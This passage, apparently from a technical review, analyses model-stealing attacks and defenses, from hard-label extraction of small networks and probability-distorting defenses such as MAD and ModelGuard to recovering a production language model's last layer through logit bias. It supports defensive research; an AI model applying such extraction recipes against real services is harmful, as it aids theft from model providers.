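Because labels do not show which neurons are on, the attacker has to gather many boundary points, try combinations of them, and discard the copies whose labels differ from the target's. Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of queries doubles with every added neuron. The computation grows as *m* · 2^(*m*² + *m* + *k*) for *m* neurons in *k* hidden layers, which is about 8 million steps for four neurons in one layer and about 10³⁴ for ten.

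The experiments accordingly used at most four neurons, though wide inputs gave some of the networks many parameters.

| Network attacked by Chen and colleagues | Neurons | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for two handwritten digits | 2 | 1,573 | about 1.3 million |
| Classifier for two kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph | 2 | 6,149 | about 5 million |
| Untrained network with random weights | 4 | 100,489 | about 107 million |

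The copy of the largest network gave the same label as the original on all of a million random inputs. Making the copy took over 1,000 queries per parameter, compared with about one per parameter to copy a logistic regression using exact confidences.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't need to try combinations. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of exponentially. The attacker follows the boundary until it bends. The boundary is flat unless a neuron turns on or off, so a bend marks a place where one does.

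With three input features, the boundary looks like a folded sheet of paper, and the crease lies in the plane where the neuron switches on or off. Many planes contain the same crease, so the attacker needs a second crease from the same neuron, found elsewhere, to identify the right one. The attacker then knows the neuron's weights except for their sign, which determines the side of the plane where the neuron is on. On that side, the values in later layers tend to change faster, so the next bend is usually closer. Because this is only a tendency, the attacker measures which side has the closer bend at many places and takes a majority vote. If the closer bend is on the correct side only 55% of the time, about 1,000 measurements give 99% confidence.

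Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters. They estimate that the attack by Chen and colleagues would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps on this network. But they left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they estimate at weeks of computing without further optimization. They also calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's formula, which a real attacker would not have. And for each layer, they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the separate steps work than that an outsider could carry them all out.

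Doing it entirely with queries would be very expensive. In their remarks on sorting, Carlini and colleagues assume about a million bends. At each bend the attacker must measure the tilt on both sides, and each side takes one bisection for each of 3,071 directions. At 20 queries per bisection, that comes to about 120 billion queries. Tramèr and colleagues gave Google's minimum price in 2016 as $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, so the queries would cost about $60 million, for a classifier that is right 52% of the time. This is a rough calculation from the published procedure, and a better procedure could cost much less.

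Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) later found a more basic obstacle in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, which examines neurons that are almost always on. A neuron that never switches causes no bend, and a single one can stop the attack. The attacker can ignore it and accept an error in the copy, or wait for it to switch, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The three researchers therefore conclude that the attack does not always run in polynomial time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports black-box experiments, in which the attacker sees only the API, on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the experiments were only partly black-box, and the reported running time relies on counts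 taken with access to the weights.

Even a perfect extraction from labels cannot recover the scale of a network's raw output, just as labels could not reveal the scale of the weights in logistic regression. Multiplying the network's last layer by a positive constant changes its confidences but none of its labels. Chen and colleagues therefore count an extraction as successful if the copy's raw output is a fixed positive multiple of the original's. For networks that these attacks can handle, returning only labels makes theft much harder but keeps very little permanently secret.

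### From solvable models to deployed networks

None of these results gives the gap for a commercial model. Both hard-label attacks assume the attacker knows the network's architecture, every layer is fully connected, and the API accepts any real numbers as input. Chen and colleagues bisected to a precision of 10⁻¹² or finer, which takes about 40 halvings. But an ordinary image file stores each color value as one of 256 levels, so an attacker can halve the range of a single value only eight times.

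Zhao and Zhu's lower bound for labels alone applies once *n* reaches *SK*/4. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that looked back at only the last two, *S* would be 2.5 billion, and the bound would start to apply at about 30 trillion samples. Real models look back at thousands of tokens, so their *S* is far larger. Zhao and Zhu acknowledge that sizes like these require a theory of students that generalize from one input to another, which students in their tabular setting cannot do.

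The simplifications also bias the estimates in different directions. An attacker who needs only 95% agreement doesn't need exact weights, so the query counts for cryptanalytic extraction are probably far too high for ordinary theft. But those counts also assume unlimited input precision, which makes them too low. The table model ignores what can be learned from one picture of a car about the next, and Zhao and Zhu's bounds also leave out any skill the student has before the attack begins. An attacker who starts from a public image model already has a student that can recognize common objects, and may need the target's labels only where the two models disagree.

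## Experiments on classifiers: claimed protection against the label-only attack

Nobody can yet calculate the gap between full probabilities and labels for an ordinary image classifier, so researchers must measure it. Several papers that propose a defense also test it against a label-only attack. Three differences between their scores show how much of the claimed protection is real. The claimed fall is the undefended score minus the naive attack's score. The maximum protection, as before, is the undefended score minus the label-only score. The actual fall is the undefended score minus the score of the best attack on the defended outputs.

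### The reverse sigmoid and its price in queries

The defense that Lee and colleagues proposed replaces each probability $y_j$ with

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\left[\,y_j - \beta\left(s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)\big) - \tfrac12\right)\right],$$

where $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function and $s^{-1}$ is its inverse. The provider chooses *β*, which sets the strength of the distortion, and *γ*, which sets its shape, and *α* rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it, and the smallest ones rise most. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.2, the car picture's probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.09 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot become 0.65, 0.17 and 0.18. Car still ranks first, but carrot now outranks truck, so a naive student learns that cars look more like carrots than like trucks.

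The formula is hard to reverse because its curve falls and then rises, so some returned values could come from either of two true probabilities. With the same settings, true probabilities of 0.01 and about 0.13 both become roughly 0.22 before the rescaling. For *K* classes, the attacker may have to consider as many as $2^K$ combinations, or 1,024 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues tried several attacks on CIFAR-10 with 19,200 queries each and measured the student's agreement with the original model.

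| Attack | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Full probabilities, no defense | 0.82 |
| Naive attack on the defended outputs | 0.40 |
| Student with the same distortion built in | 0.10 |
| Student trained with a squared-error loss | 0.18 |
| Small network trained to undo the distortion | 0.22 |
| Labels only | 0.78 |

The claimed fall is 42 points, but only 4 points remain under the label-only attack. The three attacks in the middle of the table use knowledge of the defense, yet they do worse than the naive attack, which requires none. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the distortion is hard to reverse. The 4-point limit is approximate because the defended model gave the original top label on only 85% of inputs.

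The paper's most dramatic result is on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where agreement fell from 48% to 2%. Lee and colleagues ran their defense-aware attacks only on CIFAR-10, so the paper doesn't show how much of that fall a label-only attack would undo.

They also argue that the defense raises the attacker's costs. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with undistorted probabilities reached 0.78 agreement after 4,800 queries, while the label-only attacker needed 19,200, four times as many. At the prices they quote for image services, $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, this raises the bill from $4.80–$48 to $19.20–$192. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a student trained on full probabilities reached 97% agreement with 300 images, while one trained on labels reached 96% with 19,200. The paper's claim of a 64-fold slowdown comes from this comparison, in which the bill rises from at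 most $3 to at most $192.

The factor of 64 also depends so much on the attacker's choice of student network that it is hard to turn into a security guarantee. When Lee and colleagues switched to a different student for their main tests, it reached only 93% agreement on MNIST after 19,200 queries with undistorted probabilities.

### Misdirecting the student's training

The reverse sigmoid distorts every response with the same formula. Later defenses instead compute the false probabilities that would most damage a student model. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) called their version MAD, for "maximizing angular deviation".

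Let $g_k$ be the direction in which the student's parameters would move if the response gave all the probability to class *k*. For a response *y*, the parameters move along the weighted sum $\sum_k y_k g_k$. MAD looks for a false response $\tilde y$ that turns this direction as far as possible from the true one, subject to

$$\sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon .$$

The provider doesn't have the attacker's student, so it calculates the directions on a stand-in network with random weights. It then considers each class as the sole answer, picks the one that would turn the student's direction furthest, and mixes that answer into the true probabilities until it has used up the budget *ε*. A variant called MAD-argmax considers only changes that keep the top label.

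In a test where the provider knew the student's parameters exactly, a budget of 1 turned the direction of the student's training step by 24.9 degrees on average. A step 25 degrees off course still covers about 91% of the distance in the right direction, so the student still makes progress, but more slowly. The average turn exceeded 90 degrees, which moves the student away from its goal, only at the largest possible budget, 2.

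Orekondy and colleagues tested six image classifiers, using 50,000 queries for each attack. MAD-argmax and the reverse sigmoid both cut the naive attacker's accuracy by at least 20% on every data set. When the attacker used only the top labels, it recovered up to 100% of its original accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues call keeping the top label a "pitfall" common to these defenses. Plain MAD, which can change the top label, still held the label-only student 9 points below its undefended accuracy.

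Part of MAD's advantage over the naive attack would also be available without it. On CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, MAD cut the student's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9%, and customers lost about 2 points of accuracy. Returning only labels cost the attacker up to 23.4 points on the same data set, which would leave about 41.7%, and customers' accuracy would stay the same. (They would lose the probabilities, of course.)

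A later comparison shows especially clearly how the label-only attack defeats MAD. In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker who starts with 150 real images and generates variations on them. On MNIST, MAD lowered the student's accuracy from 73.00% to 61.69% when the student trained on probabilities. When it trained on labels alone, its accuracy was 72.77% without the defense and 72.81% with it. Against MAD, an attacker who uses only labels therefore ends up 0.2 points below the undefended 73.00%, instead of 11.3 points below.

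*How to Steer Your Adversary* makes the calculation simpler and faster. In the method of *How to Steer Your Adversary*, called gradient redirection, the provider chooses a target direction *z* and pushes the student towards it. Each class then has a fixed value, $v_k = g_k \cdot z$, and the best false response follows from a short procedure:

1. Rank the classes by value.
2. Take up to *ε*/2 of probability from the classes with the lowest values.
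3. Give all of it to the class with the highest value.

Suppose *ε* is 0.40, car has the lowest value and carrot has the highest. Probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.09 for truck and 0.01 for carrot become 0.70, 0.09 and 0.21, so the label is still "car". If the model is less confident and gives 0.48 for car, 0.42 for truck and 0.10 for carrot, these become 0.28, 0.42 and 0.30, and the label changes to "truck". A label can change only when the top class leads by no more than *ε*, so the false labels fall on pictures where the model had low confidence.

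When the attacker's pictures were similar to the training data, the full defense in *How to Steer Your Adversary* raised the naive student's error on CIFAR-10 from 9% to 16.4% while adding 1 percentage point to customers' error. The paper plots its label-only results for attackers whose pictures show other kinds of object. Students trained on labels start with a higher error but lose less accuracy as the distortion grows. The paper treats these results as evidence of robustness because the label-only student does worse than the naive one in most settings.

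That comparison favors the defense too much. An attacker can train both students and keep the better one, so the protection at each setting is the smaller of the two drops in performance. When the naive student does better, distorting the probabilities hurts the attacker less than withholding them would, and once the label-only student does better, further distortion has no effect on the result. The label-only curve is nearly flat, as expected from a defense that leaves most labels unchanged.

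### Attacks that recover the probabilities

An attacker can often do better than the label-only attack. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks in which the attacker knows the defense and tries to recover the true probabilities before training a student.

In D-DAE, the attacker trains a group of small classifiers, runs their outputs through the defense, and trains another network to turn the distorted outputs back into the originals. In the lookup attack, the attacker lists many plausible probability vectors, applies the defense to each, and estimates the original by averaging those that produce the response the API returned. For the reverse sigmoid, the attacker therefore doesn't have to decide whether the original value was 0.01 or 0.13, and can use a value in between, weighted by how often each occurs. In D-DAE+, the attacker combines the two methods by training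 the network from D-DAE on the lookup attack's list.

Tang and colleagues ran these attacks on four image classifiers with 50,000 queries, starting each student from a public network already trained on ImageNet. On Caltech256, which has 256 kinds of object, the student of the undefended model reached 83.00%. With the reverse sigmoid, the label-only student reached 72.47%, D-DAE reached 80.76%, and the lookup attack reached 82.81%. With the label-preserving version of MAD, D-DAE reached 80.16% and the lookup attack 82.80%. Against the lookup attack, the best of these, the two defenses therefore lowered the student's accuracy by less than a point, while returning only labels would have kept a plain label-only student more than 10 points below the student of the undefended model.

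Tang and colleagues propose two defenses that keep the top label and limit the total change in the probabilities to *ε*. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker will train on the responses as received, and calculates the most damaging ones by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under constraints. On Caltech256, with *ε* set to 1, it produced the largest claimed fall of any defense they tested, but the actual fall was only 2.2 points.

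| Attack on ModelGuard-W, Caltech256 | Extraction accuracy | Fall from 83.00% |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 56.02% | 27.0 points |
| Labels only | 72.47% | 10.5 points |
| Labels only, with smoothing | 75.81% | 7.2 points |
| Lookup attack | 80.83% | 2.2 points |

In the smoothing attack, the attacker makes three altered copies of each picture by cropping and flipping it, queries the API with all of them, and averages the answers. If the API labels two copies "car" and one "truck", the student trains on 0.67 for car and 0.33 for truck. The attacker recovers a rough confidence value from labels alone, much as the noise attack did in membership inference. Tang and colleagues list the 75.81% for an API that returns only labels. It appears in this table because ModelGuard-W returns the same labels, which gives the attacker the same training data.

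Tang and colleagues gave the lookup attack an advantage that a real attacker would lack. They kept its table of plausible vectors to a million entries by sampling around the target model's true predictions. D-DAE, which needs no such help, did badly against ModelGuard-W, reaching 50.97%. The actual fall of 2.2 points therefore applies to an unusually well-informed attacker, and 7.2 points is the better estimate for other attackers. The result for MAD doesn't depend on this advantage, because D-DAE alone beat the plain label-only attack against MAD by almost 8 points.

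### Quantization and an impossible result

ModelGuard-S is designed to defeat recovery attacks by destroying information. It uses quantization, which means returning the same stored answer for many different true ones. For each class, the provider keeps an ordered list of stored probability vectors with that class on top, and handles each query as follows:

1. Calculate the true probabilities and find the list for their top class.
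2. Return the first stored vector whose total distance from the true one is at most *ε*.
3. If there is none, add the true vector to the end of the list and return it.

With *ε* = 1, suppose the car picture arrives first. The provider returns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and stores that answer. A second picture with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 is 0.60 away from the stored answer, so the provider returns the stored answer again. A third with 0.38, 0.27 and 0.35 is 1.04 away, so the provider returns its exact probabilities and stores them as a new entry. An attacker who sees the first answer can't tell which of the nearby vectors produced it, and the attacker's best guess is their average.

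The order keeps the answer to a given picture the same. If the provider always returned the nearest stored vector, a new entry could change an old answer and reveal that the true value lay near the border between the two. Tang and colleagues tested that version by sending 50,000 Caltech256 queries twice. The second answer differed for 2,335 of them, and averaging the two answers cut the attacker's error on those pictures from 0.300 to 0.193.

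ModelGuard-S held up far better than the other label-preserving defenses that return probabilities, but its published scores are slightly better than should be possible. An attacker can read the true top labels off its responses and run the smoothing attack on them, as with an API that returns only labels. The best score against ModelGuard-S should therefore be at least as high as the smoothing score against the label-only API.

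| Data set | No defense, best attack | Label-only API, smoothing attack | ModelGuard-S, listed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00% | 75.81% | 75.17% |
| CUB200 | 71.28% | 53.33% | 55.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 61.19% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86% | 86.16% | 85.36% |

On three of the four data sets, the maximum listed for ModelGuard-S is lower than it can be. Tang and colleagues ran the smoothing attack on ModelGuard-S, but they averaged the returned probabilities and didn't combine smoothing with labels alone. The maximum listed for ModelGuard-W on CIFAR-10, 85.63%, is also too low. The errors are only 0.5 to 1.5 points, but they change the ranking. Tang and colleagues describe ModelGuard-S as the best of all the defenses on CIFAR-10, but a label-preserving defense can't beat the label-only API.

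ModelGuard-S still does well on the corrected figures. On three data sets, the best attack tested does no better against it than with labels alone, and on CUB200 the attack does 2.2 points better. This is close to the most that a label-preserving defense can achieve against an attacker with plenty of real pictures.

### How much the maximum protection varies

These experiments also give several estimates of the maximum protection. The table uses each paper's best scores with real pictures as queries. The figures from Lee and colleagues measure agreement, and the others measure extraction accuracy.

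| Data set | Experiment | Full probabilities | Labels only | Maximum protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Orekondy and colleagues | 78.7 | 78.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Guo and colleagues | 79.6 | 69.6 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tang and colleagues | 87.9 | 86.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 50.9 | 27.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tang and colleagues | 66.0 | 61.2 | 4.8 |
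| Caltech256 | Tang and colleagues | 83.0 | 75.8 | 7.2 |
| CUB200 | Orekondy and colleagues | 65.1 | 41.7 | 23.4 |
| CUB200 | Tang and colleagues | 71.3 | 53.3 | 18.0 |

The gap is widest for the 200 bird species in both experiments that include them, probably because the small probabilities matter more when the classes are hard to tell apart. A label leaves out less information when there are ten very different classes.

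The estimates also vary a lot within a data set. Orekondy and colleagues found a gap of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and Guo and colleagues found 10.0, although both attacked with 50,000 queries using pictures from CIFAR-100. Orekondy and colleagues started their students from a pretrained public network, which may explain much of the difference, because such a student has less to learn from each response. The networks and training settings also differed. When two estimates for the same data set disagree, the one from the stronger label-only attack is the better estimate of the maximum protection. On that basis, that maximum is probably a few points for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and considerably more for fine-grained problems like identifying bird species.

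### Defenses that give some false labels

Kariyappa and Qureshi distinguish defenses that preserve accuracy from "accuracy-constrained" ones, which may return wrong labels as long as accuracy on ordinary inputs stays above a chosen level. The ceiling doesn't apply to accuracy-constrained defenses, so the label-only attack may do worse against them.

In the adaptive misinformation defense, the provider answers from a second network, trained to be wrong, whenever the model's top probability is below a threshold. On Caltech256, Tang and colleagues found that this cut the plain label-only student's accuracy from 72.47% to 67.20% and customers' accuracy from 85.67% to 84.16%. But the attacker had no reason to use labels alone, because the naive attack reached 76.22% and the lookup attack reached 82.78%, almost as high as with no defense.

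The lookup figure is weak evidence in this case. When the second network has replaced the answer, the response contains almost no trace of the true probabilities, so the attack probably succeeded because its lookup table already contained vectors close to the true predictions. The next table omits every attack that used the lookup.

| Data set | Customers' accuracy lost | Best attack on adaptive misinformation | Best attack on a label-only API | Labels only, with adaptive misinformation |
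|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 1.5 points | 77.38% | 75.81% | 67.20% |
| CUB200 | 1.0 points | 52.09% | 53.33% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 points | 64.05% | 61.19% | 52.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 84.81% | 86.16% | 80.30% |

Adaptive misinformation does better than a label-only API on two data sets and worse on the other two, and it lowers accuracy somewhat for customers on all four. Judging by the last column, it might work better if the provider gave false answers to unfamiliar pictures and also withheld the probabilities. The attacker would then have only the labels, and on CUB200 a plain label-only student would reach 27%, compared with 49% for true labels. However, Tang and colleagues did not try smoothing on those labels, so this combination has passed only a weak test.

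Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a defense trained into the model itself. During training, the model learns to give uninformative outputs for pictures unlike its own data, so the provider needs no extra network when answering queries. On CIFAR-100, the defense is claimed to cut a naive student's accuracy from 50.89% to 9.71%. But a student trained on the same model's labels reaches 22.01%, so the actual fall is at most 28.9 points.

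Most of that, 23.5 points, comes from losing the probabilities, since the label-only student reached 27.44% without any defense. The false labels account for the other 5.4 points and lower customers' accuracy from 76.63% to 75.50%. On CIFAR-10, the naive student trained on the defended probabilities reached 69.54%, and the label-only student on the undefended model reached 69.60%. A provider could have had about the same protection by returning only labels, without the defense's 0.4-point loss of accuracy. But adding the defense to a label-only API would have lowered the student's accuracy to 60.33%.

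All of these results depend on the attacker's pictures being unlike the customers'. Guo and colleagues concede that if the pictures are close enough and the query budget is sufficient, theft is "generally inevitable", because the model has to answer customers correctly. The MNIST experiments support this. With 50,000 pictures of handwritten letters, the label-only student reached 95.90% against their defense, compared with 98.84% without it.

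Mei and colleagues object to defenses that distort every response, because the distortion must stay small enough for honest customers to tolerate. Their alternative, D-ADD, gives random answers only to suspicious queries, and they claim it works against both attackers who use probabilities and attackers who use labels. The claim is plausible in principle, because a random label misleads both. But the defense depends on its detector, since attackers receive ordinary answers to any queries it misses, and honest customers receive random answers to any it flags.

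Average accuracy can hide how unevenly the extra errors fall on customers. A drop of 1.5 points means 150 more wrong answers in every 10,000, and under adaptive misinformation they go to customers with unusual pictures, who may most need a reliable answer. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a paper on a label-only attack, reports that this defense lowers a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at three increasingly strict thresholds.

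### Are higher query costs worth having?

Defenders can reply that a defense only has to make theft harder. Forcing the attacker to use only labels may multiply the number of queries needed, and Lee and colleagues point out that real inputs are often harder to get than money. An attacker can download photographs of birds, but can't easily collect thousands of medical records or pictures of a company's employees.

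Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only 1,000 real pictures and generated the rest artificially. On Caltech256, that attacker reached 63.16% with full probabilities and at most 32.02% with labels alone, a gap of 31 points. With 50,000 real pictures, the gap was 7 points. Withholding the true probabilities therefore protects a model much better when the attacker has few suitable inputs.

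Higher query counts may also help a provider notice the attack, unless the attacker spreads the queries over several accounts. Tang and colleagues add that detection works only if the attacker's queries look different from the customers'. *How to Steer Your Adversary* recommends watermarks as a second defense, which may let a provider prove a theft it failed to prevent.

These are good reasons to withhold the true probabilities, but an API that returns only labels hinders the attacker at least as much. When the attacker had 1,000 real pictures, the student reached 43.33% on Caltech256 under ModelGuard-S, 11 points more than under the label-only API. A provider who chooses ModelGuard-S in that situation gives up security to serve customers who want probabilities.

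Some customers may still find the distorted probabilities useful. Tang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities could help a customer spot pictures unlike anything in the training data, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. With a budget of up to 0.75, ModelGuard-S kept the score at 0.8 or higher, while labels alone always scored 0.5. ModelGuard-S also added very little delay. In tests by Orekondy and colleagues, MAD increased the time for one Caltech256 prediction from about 5 milliseconds to 816.

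## Language models whose text is unchanged and whose token probabilities are hidden or altered

Most customers of a language model want the text, and token probabilities are an extra. A provider can withhold or distort these probabilities without changing the text of any reply. As long as each possible reply is as likely as before, a text-only attack still works just as well. The defense can therefore at most reduce an attacker's success from what is possible with text and token probabilities to what is possible with text alone. The size of that reduction depends partly on how much the text reveals about the probabilities.

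### What a sampled token reveals

Because a language model usually draws its next token at random, a single token is weaker evidence than a classifier's label. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, an attacker who asks once has a 40% chance of seeing "no". An attacker who asks about 130 times and picks the word that appears more often has a 99% chance of identifying the more likely one.

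The number of replies determines how precisely the attacker can estimate the probabilities themselves. The share of *n* replies that contain a token estimates its probability *p* with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For *p* = 0.1, an error of 0.01 takes 0.09/0.0001 = 900 samples. Rarer tokens need more samples, about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value. An API that returns log-probabilities gives the attacker the probability in one query.

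Training on sampled text does some of this averaging automatically. In the car example, the gradient for garbage truck was −0.04 with full probabilities and +0.05 with the fixed label "car". If the API instead drew its label at random from those probabilities, the gradient would be −0.95 in the 9% of draws that gave "garbage truck" and +0.05 in the rest. The average is −0.04, the same as with full probabilities. A student trained on sampled text therefore moves in the right direction on average, but with much noisier steps. More text reduces the noise, though in the worst case it can do so slowly, according to Zhao and Zhu's rates.

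Recovering the probabilities themselves takes a very large number of queries for long texts, because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose every token in a reply had a probability of 0.9. A second reply to the same prompt would repeat the first 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time, so collecting 900 samples of the 51st token in the same context would take about 175,000 replies. Some APIs let the user write the beginning of the reply, so every query can sample from the chosen context, but 900 samples at each position of a 300-token reply would still take 270,000 queries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls exact matching over whole sequences generally intractable because there are so many sequences.

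An attacker rarely needs to do any of this. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) distinguishes the query budget from the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. With plenty of prompts, 900 queries are probably better used on 900 different questions than on repeating one. Repeating a prompt makes more sense when good prompts are scarce.

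### Input settings that expose the probabilities

So far, the attacker has seen only ordinary replies. But some API settings let an attacker extract much more from the same kind of output. One is token bias (usually called "logit bias"), which adds a number to the raw score of any token the user names. Customers use it to encourage or ban particular words.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) combined this setting with log-probabilities to extract part of several commercial models. This paper is separate from the hard-label attack by Carlini and other colleagues described earlier. At the time, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and accepted biases for up to 300 tokens. An attacker could use the bias to bring other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and correct the returned values for the bias. With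 enough queries, the attacker could recover the logits of the whole vocabulary for one prompt.

Complete lists of logits reveal a model's last layer. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix that has one row for each token. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but *h* is typically a few thousand, so the lists of logits can vary in only *h* independent ways. An attacker can count those ways to find *h*, the model's width, and can use the same data to recover the matrix up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

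OpenAI allowed tests on five of its models. Finding the width of ada (1,024) cost $1, and extracting its last layer cost $4. For babbage (2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish them. The researchers didn't extract the last layers of these two models, which they estimated would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

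Withholding the log-probabilities makes this attack require more queries but doesn't stop it. At a temperature of zero, the API always returns the token with the highest score. The attacker can then use bisection, as in the attack on logistic regression, to find the bias at which another token just overtakes it. That bias equals the difference between the two tokens' logits.

| What the API returns, with token bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
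|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log-probability of the top token, with biases limited to 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Top token only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Top token only, best search | 3.7 | 18.0 |

To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens on slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million logits. At the rates in the table, this takes about 1 million queries with log-probabilities and about 15.5 million without. Under simplifying assumptions, Carlini and colleagues calculated that attacks without log-probabilities need at least about three queries per logit at 18 bits, so their best search is close to optimal.

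After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped token bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google also modified its API. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", an option that returned them for the customer's own prompt. The researchers suggested replacing token bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would serve some of the same customers and still block the attack.

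These results imply that the right baseline for a text-preserving defense is a text-only API with the same input settings. If a provider distorts the log-probabilities but lets token bias act on the true logits, an attacker can ignore the distorted values and calculate the true ones from the tokens the model returns. With enough queries, the defense would protect almost nothing, even where token probabilities are much more useful than text.

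The attack stole only one layer of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it further, and they left open whether such attacks pose a greater threat than ordinary distillation.

### How much token probabilities add to text

The cleanest way to measure the maximum protection would be to train one student on a target model's text and another on the same text plus the probabilities. Few published comparisons are that clean, but one in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The researchers trained three smaller models of the same family to copy Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they used 15,000 explanations from Qwen2.5-7B that ended in the right answer as training data.

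Students trained on this text alone scored 59.9%, 52.6% and 45.0%, from the largest student to the smallest. Fang and colleagues also tried four methods that split the training loss equally between the text and matching the target's token probabilities. The best of the four reached 61.2%, 55.3% and 46.5%. On this task, hiding or altering the probabilities would therefore lower a student's score by an estimated 1.4 to 2.7 points at most.

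The estimate is rough. It slightly favors the students that received probabilities, because it takes the best of four methods and the training settings were tuned for those students. They also received probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned so much. The methods Fang and colleagues tested also require the student and the target model to divide text into the same tokens, so each student came from its target's family. An attacker copying a proprietary model into an unrelated open one would have to work around this requirement, so token probabilities may be even less useful in practice.

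Other studies might find a larger gap. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that blending text and probabilities improves distillation, and its theory suggests that either alone can be suboptimal. An attacker who has the probabilities also has the text, so comparing students trained only on text with students trained only on probabilities could underestimate the maximum protection.

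*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used the same teacher and data set for both methods and measured how many training examples the students memorized. The rates were similar, and about 70% of the memorized examples were the same. This is weak evidence that the two methods produce similar students, since it doesn't measure what the students can do.

Attacks that use only text have also improved. The standard method trains the student to reproduce the target model's replies. According to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), this makes the student vulnerable to exposure bias. After making a mistake, the student has to continue from text unlike the target's replies, which are all it was trained on.

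In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a second model to distinguish the student's replies from the target's. The student writes its own replies and is rewarded when the second model classifies them as the target's. The attacker can reuse the target's stored replies throughout this training without querying the target again. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became comparable to its target, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of everyday chat requests.

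Chi and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only text can get very close to a strong target on at least one common use, chat, so a text-preserving defense has little left to protect there. They did not have GPT-5-Chat's token probabilities, so their result can't show how much better a student trained on them would have been. Parity in chat, as graded by another language model, also doesn't establish parity on harder tasks.

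### A defense that transforms the logits

Fang and colleagues measured these students to test a defense in which the provider multiplies the logits by a matrix before returning them. The provider trains the matrix in advance to balance two aims, keeping the correct next token likely and turning a stand-in student's training step away from its true direction, much as MAD does for image classifiers. In one run, the angle between the true and altered directions settled at about 101.5 degrees, which would move the stand-in student slightly backwards.

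The defended model also generates its text from the transformed logits, so the text changes. In one example, the original model counts birds by multiplying the number of trees by the number of birds in each, while the defended model lists the trees one by one. Both answer 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the target's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. As tested, the defense doesn't preserve the text, so the ceiling doesn't strictly apply to it. A provider could preserve the text and avoid the loss of accuracy by generating the text from the original logits and transforming only the returned probabilities.

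The largest drop in accuracy that Fang and colleagues highlight is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one of the four methods, the defense cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter student model from 62.9% to 51.0%. The table compares training that uses no token probabilities to the best of the four methods, with and without the defense.

| Test | Student's parameters | Probabilities, no defense | Probabilities, with defense | No probabilities |
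|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 74.1 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 63.8 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
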